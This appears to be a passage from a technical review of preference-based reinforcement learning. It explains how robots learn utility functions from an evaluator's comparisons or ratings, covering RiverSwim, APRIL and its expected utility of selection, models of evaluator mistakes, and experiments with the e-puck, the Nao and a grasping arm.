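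The first term, half the sum of the squared weights, keeps the weights small. With hundreds of weights and only a few dozen runs, many different scores would fit the ranking perfectly, and this term provides a rule for choosing among them. A complete ranking of t runs provides t(t − 1)/2 pairwise constraints, or 741 for 39 runs.

Roboticists still learn linear scores from comparisons. *CRED* (2026) describes learning weights on trajectory features by asking a person which of two trajectories she prefers, though the designers supply the features.

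### The RiverSwim example

The group analysed the method on RiverSwim, a standard toy problem. Its states form a line, with the agent starting at the left end and the goal at the right. A policy assigns "left" or "right" to each state. The agent moves right until it reaches the first state marked "left" and never gets past it, so the farthest state it reaches describes its behaviour completely. The evaluator prefers the policy that takes the agent farther. For this analysis, μ[i] is 1 if the agent visits state i and 0 otherwise.

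Suppose there are six states, and the evaluator has ranked three policies that reach states 2, 4 and 5. The program then finds these weights and scores:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reaches 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Learned weight | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | |

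All three policies visit states 1 and 2, so weights on those states cannot separate them. The second policy has to score 1 more than the first, and the two differ only in states 3 and 4. The program splits the point equally between these states, because ½² + ½² is less than 1² + 0². The third policy has to score 1 more than the second, and only state 5 can provide that point.

The equal gaps between the scores come from the margin, not the evaluator, so we can't infer from them which gambles she would accept. This did little harm in the 2011 method, because the policies themselves were deterministic and the evaluator judged each by a single run.

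State 6 is the goal, but its weight is 0 because no ranked run has reached it. A policy that reaches it scores 2, the same as one that stops at state 5, so maximizing this score alone would not favour going on to the goal.

A state's weight can also rise early in training and fall later, because it reflects how runs that visit the state compare with the runs the evaluator has seen so far. *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) describes an example in which a real robot was trained to drive up to another one. States halfway to the target gained weight after the first comparisons and lost it again later. While most runs get nowhere, reaching the halfway point is a good sign. Once some runs reach the target, time spent halfway counts against a run because it leaves less time at the target.

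### Searching for the next policy

To make the robot try something new, Akrour and colleagues added an exploration term. The robot looks for the policy with the highest value of

F(μ) = U(μ) + α · E(μ)

where E(μ) is the difference between this run and the most similar run in the archive. To compare two runs, let a be the number of states that only the first visits, b the number that only the second visits, and c the number that both visit. Their difference is

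(a + b − c) / (√(a + c) · √(b + c))

It is −1 for two runs that visit exactly the same states and 2 for two runs that visit the same number of states but share none.

In the RiverSwim example, the archived run most similar to one that reaches state 6 is the run that reaches state 5. The difference is (1 + 0 − 5)/(√6 · √5), or about −0.73. The new policy therefore has a total of 2 − 0.73α, which is higher than the best archived policy's 2 − α for any positive α. But if α is above about 2.7, the policy that reaches the goal has a lower total than one that never leaves state 1, whose utility and exploration term are both 0.

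After a successful demonstration, the program increases α by a constant factor. After an unsuccessful one, it reduces α by a smaller factor, so that several failures cancel one success. The program therefore explores more after successes, which may seem surprising. The group took the idea from evolutionary search, where frequent success suggests that the search can take larger steps.

Evolutionary search also generates the new policies. The program cannot calculate how a change in the network's weights would change F, because it can only find out how a policy behaves by running it. It therefore makes seven copies of the current best policy, each with random changes to the weights, runs them, and starts the next round from the best one. The random changes become larger if a round brings an improvement and slightly smaller otherwise. In the maze, the robot demonstrated the best policy after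 ten rounds.

Because a robot with random weights usually does nothing worth ranking, the program chooses the first two demonstrations by a special rule. From a batch of random policies, it picks the one that spreads its time most evenly over many states, and then the one that differs most from the first. After the first few demonstrations, a purely random start did about as well.

Akrour and colleagues proved that the method reaches the goal in RiverSwim. They generate new policies by switching the action in each of the N states between "left" and "right" with probability 1/N. A policy generated this way from the best one so far goes a step further with probability at least 1/(eN), where e ≈ 2.72. With six states that is about 6%, so the learner needs at most about 16 attempts on average. They also showed that the learner will demonstrate such a policy after generating it, provided α is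 small enough. Repeating this process takes the agent to the right end.

The proof covers only RiverSwim, with an evaluator who never makes a mistake. RiverSwim is also unusually easy for a learner that improves in small steps, because it has no dead ends and the evaluator can see every step towards the goal. The group had no such guarantee for neural networks in a maze and tested those by experiment.

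### Experiments in a grid, in a maze and with two robots

The group ran each simulated experiment 41 times, with a fixed rule as the evaluator, and averaged the results. They compared their method with two main alternatives. In the first, which they call Expert-Only, the same evolutionary search uses the evaluator's preferences directly instead of a learned score, so the evaluator has to judge every policy. The second is novelty search, a method by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley that ignores the evaluator and always picks the policy least like the earlier ones.

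The first task was a version of RiverSwim on a 4 × 4 grid. The robot had 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one and stay there. Novelty search found an optimal policy sooner, at the 20th demonstration, while Preference-based Policy Learning took until about the 30th. The grid is so small that exploration alone soon finds the goal. The billions of possible policies produce only 6,334 different descriptions of behaviour, few enough for the program to check them all. After its first success, however, novelty search went on to other behaviours. Within 100 demonstrations it had found two optimal policies on average, while the preference-based learner had found about 25.

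The maze was much harder, and novelty search did worse there than Expert-Only. The robot needed an average of 39 demonstrations to reach the green zone with the learned score, and 140 without it. The researchers attribute the reduction to the score filtering out unpromising policies before the evaluator sees them. They also tried learning the score from the network's 121 weights, but that score was too inaccurate to reduce the number of demonstrations, which supports their decision to learn it from behaviour instead.

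In the third task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together. The rule counted the tiles that either robot visited while the two were close to each other. Most policies let the robots wander apart, and the robots' sensors could hardly distinguish the other robot from an obstacle. The learned score reduced the number of demonstrations by a factor of about 10.

These savings are in runs the evaluator has to watch, and the savings in comparisons may be smaller. The method needs each new run's place in the whole ranking. If the evaluator finds that place by comparing the new run with the middle one in the list and halving the list each time, ranking 39 runs can take up to 171 comparisons. Expert-Only checks only whether a new policy beats the best one so far, so its 140 runs need about 140 comparisons. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues removed the need for a full ranking by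 asking the evaluator to compare each new run only with the previous best.

The fixed rules were also easier to learn from than a person would be. In the maze, the rule preferred the run that came closer to the green zone or got there sooner, and it declared a tie only if the difference was less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps. A person watching two failed runs of 2,000 steps might not notice that one came slightly closer. Counting tiles by eye while also watching the distance between two robots would be even harder. Akrour acknowledged in 2024 that research on preference-based reinforcement learning had still mostly used simulated users.

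The group designed the method for real robots without a simulator, but the experiments do not establish how practical that is. With seventy trials per demonstration, the robot needs about 2,600 trials to solve the maze, or more than five million time steps. At ten steps a second, a physical robot would have to drive nonstop for six days.

### Where the behavioural description falls short

Akrour and colleagues name the growth of the representation as the method's main limitation. A smaller ε gives a finer description but many more clusters. If the ten numbers in the log varied independently, halving ε could multiply the number of clusters by up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In practice sensor readings are related, so the growth is slower, but it is still exponential. Each new cluster adds a weight, and the program has to learn all the weights from the same few dozen rankings. The researchers planned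 to use small clusters only where a finer description matters.

The description also depends on where the robot starts, since a run that begins beside a wall will include more time near it. They suggest leaving the first part of each run out of the log to reduce this effect.

The method also cannot represent that an evaluator liked or disliked only part of a run, such as a collision near the end of an otherwise good attempt. It lowers the weights of whatever states are more common in the rejected run, whether or not they were related to the collision. The researchers suggest treating each run as a collection of fragments, a few of which account for the judgement. They listed this idea as future work in 2011, 2012 and 2013.

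### Comparing short segments from the same starting point

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University had the evaluator compare two short segments that start from the same state, rather than whole runs. They argued that the INRIA method needs long runs, because a short run gives a poor estimate of how a policy divides its time between states. They also thought short segments are easier for a person to judge. In most of their experiments, a segment lasted 10 or 20 time steps. For riding a bicycle they used 300, which was only a few seconds because the simulation's time steps were so short.

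They also make a different assumption about how the evaluator decides. Instead of a score for each state, she has a target policy in mind, with unknown parameters θ*, and prefers the segment that looks more like what this policy would have done. The distance between two segments τ and τ′ is the sum of the differences between their states and actions at each time step:

f(τ, τ′) = Σₜ ( ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖ )

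The distance d(τ, θ*) from a segment to the target policy is the average of f over the segments that the target policy would produce from the same starting state. The probability that the evaluator prefers the first of two segments is then

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = Φ( [d(τ₂, θ*) − d(τ₁, θ*)] / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ, which was 1 in the experiments, allows for mistakes. If the first segment is at a distance of 2 from the target policy and the second at a distance of 3, the evaluator should pick the first about 84% of the time.

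The learner then infers the target policy from her answers. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over policies that favours small parameters, and multiplies each policy's prior probability by the probability of the recorded answers if that policy were the target. This gives the posterior, which has no simple formula, so the learner samples from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo, a method that uses the slope of the posterior to move through the parameter space towards likely values. It adopts the sampled policy with the highest posterior probability. It never learns a reward or runs a reinforcement learning algorithm.

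Wilson and colleagues search directly over policy parameters, but they simulate each candidate policy and compare its behaviour with the segments, so they never assume that similar parameters mean similar behaviour. Their method is therefore consistent with the INRIA result that a score learned from parameters is useless. Their policies were also much simpler than INRIA's, with between 12 and 100 parameters applied to a few given features, such as the angle and speed of a pole. However, the method needs a simulator that can start in any state, which the INRIA group had ruled out for swarms. It also has to run many simulations to take each new answer into account.

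A random pair of segments often shows nearly the same behaviour twice, so the researchers tested two ways of choosing better pairs. The first draws two policies from the posterior and shows their segments only if they are likely to differ clearly. The second generates candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer should change the posterior most, which takes about ten times as much computation.

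They tested the method on four standard simulated tasks, and it learned the target policy in all of them, even with random pairs. Choosing the pairs helped most with the underpowered car in the valley, where the learner needed more than 500 random queries to match its performance with 50 chosen by the second method. It helped little with swinging up a two-link robot, where 25 random queries were enough, or with balancing a bicycle. The researchers started all the bicycle segments close to balance, because from most other positions the bicycle falls over whatever the rider does, so the two segments look alike.

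The evaluator in these tests was again a program. It had a target policy designed by hand by the researchers, and it generated its answers with the same distance formula and error model that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore show that the learner can recover a target policy when its assumptions are exactly right. Christiano and colleagues later questioned whether the method would work with real human feedback. The formula also needs a single target policy to measure distance from, and a person who wants a robot to cross a maze may not have one in mind, because she may be happy with any good route. It also cannot represent a preference for a run that is better than the target policy, since any departure from the target counts against a segment.

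To judge short segments of the car task, the evaluator must already know how to solve it. A good driver first reverses up the slope behind the car to gain speed. In a ten-step segment, this looks like driving away from the goal, so an evaluator who doesn't know the trick would prefer the wrong segment. If she watches two complete runs instead, she only has to notice which car got out.

Whole runs take longer to watch and, as Akrour and colleagues conceded in 2013, may lead to more mistakes. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, which did not have to start from the same state. They collected roughly 100 times as many comparisons as the INRIA group with less than ten times as much human effort. By 2013 the INRIA researchers also wanted to learn from short pieces of behaviour, and they expected the main difficulty to be finding the right states for those pieces to start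 from.

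## Choosing which behaviours to compare and allowing for mistaken answers

In the 2011 method, the weight α set how much the robot valued novelty, and a rule of thumb raised or lowered α. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues replaced α with an estimate of how much the robot would gain from the evaluator's next answer. Their new algorithm, APRIL, keeps the rest of the 2011 cycle, but the evaluator only has to compare each new run with the best earlier one. APRIL treats every answer as correct, an assumption the group dropped after training a real robot.

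### Expected utility of selection

A few dozen comparisons rule out some utility functions but leave a great many that agree with every answer. The 2011 method picked one of these, the one with the smallest weights, and searched for a policy that scored well on it. APRIL takes all of them into account. For each function, it takes the score of the new behaviour τ or of the best old behaviour τ*, whichever is higher, and then averages these scores:

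EUS(τ) = E[ max( U(τ), U(τ*) ) ]

EUS stands for expected utility of selection, and E is the average over the utility functions that are still possible. The formula uses the higher score because the robot can keep whichever behaviour the evaluator selects.

Suppose that only two utility functions remain, A and B, and that they are equally likely:

| Behaviour | Worth under A | Worth under B | Plain average | EUS |
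|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best old one | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | |
| Risky new one | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 |
| Safe new one | 2 | 2 | 2 | (2 + 2)/2 = 2 |

The robot should demonstrate the risky behaviour, although the safe one is worth more on average. If A is correct, the evaluator prefers the risky behaviour and the robot gains a behaviour worth 3. If B is correct, she rejects it and the robot keeps its old one, worth 2. The safe behaviour would be the right choice only if the robot had to adopt a behaviour without asking her.

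This also makes exploration worthwhile without a separate bonus. In the RiverSwim example, the 2011 method gave the unvisited goal state a weight of 0, so a new policy that reached it scored 2, the same as the best old policy. But the rankings contain no information about that state, and its weight could also be 1 or −1. If both are equally likely, the new policy scores 3 or 1. EUS averages the better of the new and old policies' scores in each case, which gives (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5.

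Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier had published the criterion in 2010 for online recommendation, where a customer picks her favourite from a small set of products. They wanted to maximize the expected posterior utility, which is the expected score of the best option overall once the program has the customer's answer. This takes a lot of computation, because to evaluate each question the program has to search for the best option once for every possible answer. They proved that if answers are always correct, the question with the highest EUS also has the highest expected posterior utility. This holds because any question has a best behaviour after each of its two answers, and a direct comparison of those two behaviours has an EUS at least as high as the original question's expected posterior utility. Viappiani and Fürnkranz later sat on the committee for Akrour's thesis, *Robust Preference-based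 Reinforcement Learning* (2014).

The proof assumes that the program can choose both behaviours. APRIL always uses the best old run as one of them, so that the evaluator has only one new run to watch, and this can reduce the value of the comparison. In 2013, Akrour and colleagues gave a reason to expect the loss to be modest. If the program first picks the behaviour with the highest expected utility and then the best partner for it, the pair achieves at least 75% of the optimal value when the evaluator makes no mistakes. The best old run should have a high expected utility, though not necessarily the highest.

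### APRIL's two approximations

The utility functions that agree with the answers form a region in a space with one dimension for each sensori-motor state. A new run divides this region into functions that rank the new run above the best old run and functions that rank it below. Calculating EUS requires each part's average function and probability. An exact calculation is impractical in so many dimensions, so Akrour and colleagues approximated both.

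For the average function, they used the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the part. The program finds it by solving the margin problem of 2011 twice, once with the added constraint that the new run wins and once with the constraint that it loses. For the probability, they used 1/F, where F is the value of the expression that the margin problem minimizes. F is high when the answers can only hold by a narrow margin, which suggests that the part is small. As long as no pair falls short of the margin, a part with twice the margin counts four times as much. The estimate is

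AEUS(τ) = U⁺(τ)/F⁺ + U⁻(τ*)/F⁻

where + marks the solution in which the new run wins and − the solution in which it loses. When chance affects the runs, the program averages this over several runs of the same policy, 11 of them in one experiment.

To test the approximations, Akrour and colleagues set a random utility function as the target and generated 1,000 random points to stand for behaviours. Without knowing the target, the program chose which point to compare with the best so far. Its choices were nearly as good as those of a program that estimated EUS from 10,000 sampled utility functions. As the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, the approximation gradually became less accurate, because the centre of the largest ball approximates the true average less well in higher dimensions. The sampled estimate also became less accurate, since 10,000 samples cover a space of 100 dimensions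 thinly, and the advantage over random choice began to shrink. The descriptions in the 2011 maze had up to nearly 1,000 dimensions, far more than this test covered. The approximate criterion also lacks the guarantees that Viappiani and Boutilier proved for the exact one.

### Fifteen answers or one demonstration

Akrour and colleagues then compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on two simulated tasks, averaging the results over 101 runs. Inverse reinforcement learning started with an expert's demonstration, while APRIL received one answer for each behaviour it showed. In both tasks, a fixed rule answered instead of a person.

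One task used the underpowered car in the valley. Under the rule, the better run was the one that reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it, the one that came closer. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy after seven rounds on average, and APRIL matched this after about 15 answers. The researchers thought inverse reinforcement learning needed seven rounds because it lacked state descriptions designed by an expert. A run ended when the car reached the top, so the automatic description never included the goal, and the program could only learn that everywhere else was bad.

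The other task was the cancer simulation, now with 12 months of treatment instead of six, any dose between 0 and 1, and random disturbances to the patient's state. Inverse reinforcement learning needed two rounds, and APRIL again needed about 15 answers. Under the rule, the better treatment was the one that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. That made any two treatments comparable, so the experiment had none of the incomparable outcomes for which Fürnkranz and colleagues had used the simulation.

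CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary search method, stayed well behind on both tasks. On these tasks, about 15 one-bit answers were as useful as a demonstration. It is harder to tell how much of this result comes from APRIL's new way of choosing runs, because Akrour and colleagues did not test the 2011 method on the same tasks.

### A threshold for mistakes

A mistaken answer is dangerous for APRIL because it rules out the true utility function, which no longer agrees with all the answers. APRIL is also unlikely to detect the mistake, because when there are far fewer answers than weights, some utility function will nearly always fit every answer, including the wrong one. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* that experience with a real robot convinced them that they had to deal with mistakes. Evaluators sometimes chose the wrong run by accident, and sometimes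 both runs were so bad that the choice meant little.

The group's solution assumes that the evaluator can err only when two runs are close in utility. Let z = U(τ₁) − U(τ₂), and let d be a threshold. The probability that she prefers τ₁ is

- 1 if z > d
- (d + z)/(2d) if z is between −d and d
- 0 if z < −d

With d = 0.5 and z = 0.25, the probability is 0.75/1 = 0.75. It falls to 0.5 when the runs are equally good and reaches 1 when the first is better by 0.5.

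The Bradley-Terry model gives only 0.56 for a difference of 0.25, but that is partly a matter of scale. If we multiply the utilities by 4.4 before applying it, both models give 0.75 at that point:

| Difference z | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold model, d = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry, rescaled | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the evaluator could get any comparison wrong, although the chance shrinks quickly as the difference in utility grows. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that she answers at random. Under the threshold model, she is always right once the difference exceeds d. If the program used a fixed d and she made one mistake on a larger difference, it would have to reject the true utility function permanently.

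Akrour and colleagues therefore allow d to differ from one answer to the next. They assume only that it lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum M, with every value equally likely. This suits an evaluator who changes her mind or shares the job with others. Averaging over d gives a smooth curve:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1/2 + (z/2M) · (1 + ln(M/|z|)) for differences up to M

With M = 1 and z = 0.25, the result is about 0.80. The designer only has to choose M, which is in the same units as utility, so it is easier to interpret than the spread of a bell curve. But M must be large enough, because the model assigns zero probability to a mistake when the gap in utility is wider than M.

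The program fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and starts with all utility functions equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies each function's probability by the probability that function gave to the answer. Suppose M is 1, function A puts the first run ahead by 0.25, and function B puts the second ahead by the same amount. If the evaluator picks the first run, A becomes four times as likely as B. If she was wrong, two correct answers about similar pairs are enough to make B four times as likely as A. To average over this distribution, the program draws thousands of sample functions and weights them by their probabilities, so it does not need APRIL's largest balls.

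### The cost of ignoring mistakes when choosing a question

Mistakes also make the choice of question harder. EUS assumes that the robot keeps the better of two behaviours, but it may keep the worse one if the evaluator makes a mistake. Akrour and colleagues proved that such mistakes reduce utility by at most about M/19.6 on average.

The bound comes from multiplying the size of a mistake by its probability. The evaluator often errs when two runs are nearly equal, but these mistakes are small, and it hardly ever errs when the runs differ by almost M. The expected loss is greatest at a difference of about 0.28M, where the evaluator is wrong about 18% of the time. This gives an expected loss of 0.28M × 0.18, or about 0.05M.

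The program can therefore choose its question as if the evaluator never erred, and account for mistakes only when it updates its beliefs. Compared with asking the best possible question, this loses at most M/19.6 in expected posterior utility. However, the bound covers only the next answer, and it assumes that the program finds the question with the highest EUS, which it does not always do in practice.

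To find a good behaviour to demonstrate, the program draws one utility function from its current distribution and uses reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for it. It then averages all the functions that rank this policy's behaviour above the best old run, computes the best policy for that average, and repeats. The EUS never falls from one round to the next, but the process may stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the program repeats the search from several other utility functions and keeps the best result. Most versions of this search need a model of how actions change the robot's state, which the random changes to network weights used in 2011 did not.

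### Training the e-puck robot

In the group's test with a real robot, the researchers themselves were the evaluators. An e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, had to drive up to a stationary robot with its lights on. The researchers defined 16 states by hand, one for each combination of five distances and three directions to the lights, plus one for when nothing was in sight. The robot had five actions, such as turning left or driving forward for three time steps. After each run of 80 time steps, the evaluator put the robot back at the start and activated its front sensors if the run was better than the best so far, or its back sensors if it was worse.

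The researchers trained the robot five times, and each time it learned to reach the target after five answers. In one session, the evaluator's third answer wrongly favoured a run that spent much less time at the target. The weight of "nothing in sight" rose above all the others and the robot's policy became worse, but it recovered after one more answer. This is encouraging, though the task was easy because the robot could reach the target without losing sight of it and the researchers had supplied a table of how each action changes the state.

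Akrour and colleagues also describe a third answer, which the evaluator gave through the side sensors when a run was neither better nor worse. The program recorded it as two opposite preferences, which together favour utility functions that score both runs equally. With this option, the evaluator doesn't have to choose arbitrarily between two useless runs. But the program would also record two runs as equally good when she finds them incomparable, a distinction that mattered to the Darmstadt and Marburg researchers.

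### Programming by Feedback

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, applied the same method to a wider set of tasks. They compared two of the results with those of Wilson and colleagues, whose evaluator judged short segments instead of whole runs:

| Task | Who answered | Answers needed | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 25 states | Program | About 30 | |
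| Pole on a cart | Program | 2 | About 15 |
| Bicycle | Program | 15 | About 20 |
| Nao robot, 13 states | Not stated | 10 | |
| Nao robot, 20 states | Not stated | 24 | |

In the grid, the robot started in the centre and had to reach a corner, and each move failed half the time. The researchers attribute the 30 answers needed to the description of a run, which recorded the time spent in each state but not which states were next to each other. In an earlier version of the experiment, only three-quarters of the runs had learned to reach the target after 60 answers. The researchers attributed that to using too few sample utility functions and to the rule that generated the answers, which rewarded reaching the target but not staying there. They changed both, so it's unclear which change helped more.

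The program needed only two answers to learn to balance the pole, but the task required a good deal of preparation. The researchers described each run by nine numbers, each measuring the time spent near a particular combination of angle and speed. One of these combinations was close to perfect balance, so the program mainly had to learn to favour it. It also used 33,000 random steps, almost an hour's worth at ten steps a second, to learn how the pole moves.

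For the bicycle, the policy was a neural network with 210 weights, and the program used CMA-ES to search for good weights. Akrour and colleagues attribute their advantage over Wilson's method to learning a score for behaviour, which took about a fifth as many parameters as learning the policy directly. But the two methods cannot really be ranked by the number of answers alone, because they require different judgements. Akrour's method also required more watching per answer. Wilson's 20 comparisons each showed two segments of 300 time steps, or 12,000 steps in all, while a single successful ride in the 2014 experiment lasted 30,000.

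The Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, had to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, within ten actions. With 13 states, the shortest route took five actions, which left room for detours. With 20 states, the shortest route took all ten, so a run reached the target only if every action was right, and the robot needed more than twice as many answers. The researchers averaged the results over five runs.

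*Programming by Feedback* does not specify who compared the Nao robot's behaviours. On their conference poster for the paper, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues label the test "Training in-situ" and remark that "all experts (and us) made mistakes". This suggests that the answers came from people, some of them outside the group. But the remark may also refer to the e-puck, and neither the paper nor the poster states how many evaluators there were or how often they were wrong.

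### Why distrust led to more mistakes

In the grid experiment, a program acted as the evaluator and answered according to the threshold model, with a maximum threshold of M_E. The learner assumed a maximum of M_A, so it underestimated the evaluator's competence when M_A was larger than M_E. The researchers tried values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for each, with M_A never below M_E.

As expected, the robot learned faster from a more competent evaluator, and M_A had a smaller effect. The evaluator also made more mistakes when the learner underestimated her competence, even though her rule for answering was the same.

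The evaluator's error rate depended on the runs she had to compare. A learner with a high M_A changes its beliefs only a little after each answer, so it improves slowly and keeps demonstrating poor runs. Poor runs are close in utility, which makes the evaluator more likely to misjudge them. With M_E = 0.25, she errs about 24% of the time when two runs differ by 0.05, but only about 1% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Her mistakes slow the learner further, so it shows her more poor runs. With a low M_A and a competent evaluator, the learner soon produces runs that are easier to tell apart, and her error rate falls.

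Akrour and colleagues conclude that a good start matters most, because the first few runs are the worst and the hardest to compare. That seems right, and it fits the care they took in 2011 over the first two demonstrations. They never let the learner overestimate the evaluator, so the finding does not mean that more trust is always better. The third answer in the e-puck experiment shows how far one wrong answer can mislead a robot. The evidence also comes from a single small grid in which errors depended only on the difference in utility, whereas a tired or inattentive person may make mistakes even when the difference is large.

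### Asking for ratings instead

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) at TU Darmstadt tried to get more information from each answer. In *Active Reward Learning*, they had a person rate runs on a numerical scale. They accepted that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones, but objected that a comparison yields only one bit and cannot express a strong preference. They cited a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller, who found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge something that varies along one dimension, enough to distinguish roughly 3 to 15 levels. This finding does not establish whether people can judge a robot's grasp as finely.

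The method trains a reward model and a policy together. It summarizes each run by a few numbers that the designer chose, such as the forces at the robot's fingertips. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar cases, estimates how the person would rate the run and how uncertain that estimate is. The robot learns from these estimates, so it can practise on many runs that nobody has rated.

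The program chooses which run to show from those the robot has already made, picking the one most likely to beat the best so far. Suppose the best has a rating of 800. A run with an estimate of 750 and a standard deviation of 100 has a 31% chance of beating it, while one with an estimate of 790 and a standard deviation of 10 has only a 16% chance. The program picks the first, despite its lower estimate. The person is asked to rate the run only if the program's uncertainty about it is large compared with the person's usual error. In one simulated task, raising the required ratio of uncertainty to error from 1.3 to 1.5 cut the number of ratings by about half, with a moderate effect on performance.

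In the simulated tasks in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), a program gave most of the ratings. In one of these tasks, the robot learned about equally well from a person's ratings. The paper discloses that the researchers themselves gave the ratings in the real-robot tests.

In the main test, a robot arm with a five-fingered hand had to pick up a cardboard box filled with metal bars, without a camera. The rater scored grasps between −1,000 and 1,000. The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials of 150 attempts each, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial needed more ratings because a thumb joint broke after about 80 attempts. The old grasp no longer worked, and the robot began to try unfamiliar ones, which the program sent to the rater for scoring until it had found a replacement.

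For comparison, Daniel and colleagues wrote a simple reward that aimed for a certain total force across the fingers. With this reward, the robot learned to pick up the box but not to keep it the right way up. People easily took the box's orientation into account in their ratings. The learned reward model also worked for a wooden pestle without any new ratings. The two objects were similar in size, so the robot could aim for similar finger forces with a different grip.

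In 2015, the group changed how the program decides what to ask. The earlier rule measured uncertainty about the reward, so the program kept asking after the robot's behaviour had stopped changing. The new rule, expected policy divergence, calculates how much the robot's next policy would change, averaged over the ratings the person might plausibly give. The program asks only if this average exceeds a threshold. Like EUS, the rule scores an answer by its effect on what the robot will do, so the program can leave parts of the reward model inaccurate if they make no difference to the policy.

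When a simulated robot had to swing up a pendulum, the new rule needed less than half as many ratings as the old one and led to slightly better behaviour. A real robot then learned the task in all three trials, with about eight ratings on average. The INRIA group's learners had needed from two answers, for the pole on a cart, to about 30, for the grid, but the tasks and the descriptions of the runs were different. Daniel and colleagues found ratings competitive with demonstrations but did not test them against comparisons, so they did not establish that ratings provide more useful information. They left a study of non-expert users for later.

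## Working out which steps a preference is about

A rating, like a comparison, covers the whole run, so it does not show the robot which of its movements led to it. In the INRIA maze, an ordinary reward signal would give the learner 2,000 numbers per run, one for each step. The evaluator's comparison of two runs gives it at most one bit about 4,000 steps.

In his doctoral thesis at TU Darmstadt, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth (2017) distinguishes three ways in which a preference gives less information than a reward. It covers a whole run instead of a step, it leaves out the size of the difference, and it rates a run only relative to another. His experiments suggest that the first limitation matters most.

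### What one comparison identifies

Suppose the learner scores a run by adding up a score u for each state it passes through. Two maze runs are identical until the last step, when one enters the green zone and the other enters a dead end. The evaluator prefers the run that reached the zone. The shared states cancel in the difference:

U(τ₁) − U(τ₂) = u(green zone) − u(dead end)

The learner finds out that the green zone is better than the dead end, and nothing about the corridor that led to both.

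If the runs differ in two places, the answer is ambiguous. Say the better run took a ramp to the green zone and the worse one took a tunnel to the dead end. Now the answer only shows that

u(ramp) + u(green zone) > u(tunnel) + u(dead end)

which can hold even if the tunnel is the better route. The INRIA method of 2011 would split the credit equally, with weights of ¼ for the ramp and the zone and −¼ for the tunnel and the dead end. To separate them, the evaluator would have to compare a run that took the tunnel and still reached the zone.

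Comparing runs of equal length also does not determine the general level of the scores. This matters when the agent can end a run early, because it gains by continuing if every step has a positive score and by stopping if every score is negative.

### Dividing the credit among shared states

The policy iteration algorithm of 2012 avoided the problem by crediting the result of each rollout to its first action alone. It learned nothing from the hundreds of later choices. In two papers of 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz tried to use those as well. Their method, every-visit preference Monte Carlo, looks for states that both runs passed through but in which they took different actions. Each round works as follows:

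1. The agent makes a small number of runs from one starting state. In the first, it chooses its actions partly at random.
2. In later runs it follows its current best policy until it reaches a state that an earlier run visited. There it again chooses partly at random, so that it can try a different action.
3. The evaluator compares every two runs. Two runs give one preference, and ten give 45.
4. For each preference, the program estimates how much better the winner's action was in each shared state.
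5. It moves its table of action comparisons part of the way towards these estimates and updates the policy.

Wirth and Fürnkranz estimated step 4 in two ways. The probabilistic version assumes that the agent acts optimally outside the shared states, so that the reason for the preference must lie within them. Before the answer, each run is equally likely to have taken the better action in any shared state. The chance that a run wins is then the proportion of shared states in which it did so. If there are K shared states, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the winner's action was the better one in a particular state:

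P = (K + 1) / 2K = 1/2 + 1/(2K)

The probability is 1 with one shared state, 0.75 with two, and 0.55 with ten. The amounts above 0.5 always sum to 0.5 across the shared states, so the formula divides a single preference equally among them, and with 100 shared states each gets only 0.005. The formula's assumption is also false early in training, when the current policy is far from optimal.

The numeric version instead assumes that every step of a run earned about the same reward. Wirth argues that this fits many tasks, such as navigation with a fixed penalty per step. The program can then use the runs' lengths to estimate how the rest of one compares with the rest of another. Suppose two attempts at balancing a pole last 100 and 50 steps and share a state after ten steps. With the discount factor of 0.98 that he used, the formula rates the longer run's action in that state about 10% better,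 based only on the runs' lengths. The evaluator never reveals the size of the difference, so the program is designed to assume the smallest possible one.

Wirth tested both versions on the pole, on the underpowered car and on the acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing itself up. A program answered by comparing the discounted rewards of the runs. The versions needed very different numbers of preferences per round to learn reliably:

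| Task | Probabilistic version | Numeric version |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 15 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |
| Acrobot | 45 | 1 |

Where one preference per round was enough, asking for more before updating the policy wasted answers. The 2012 algorithm would have needed at least 300 preferences per round in these tasks. By Wirth's count, the preferences that the new method needed to finish learning either the pole or the car task would have been enough for only one round of the 2012 algorithm.

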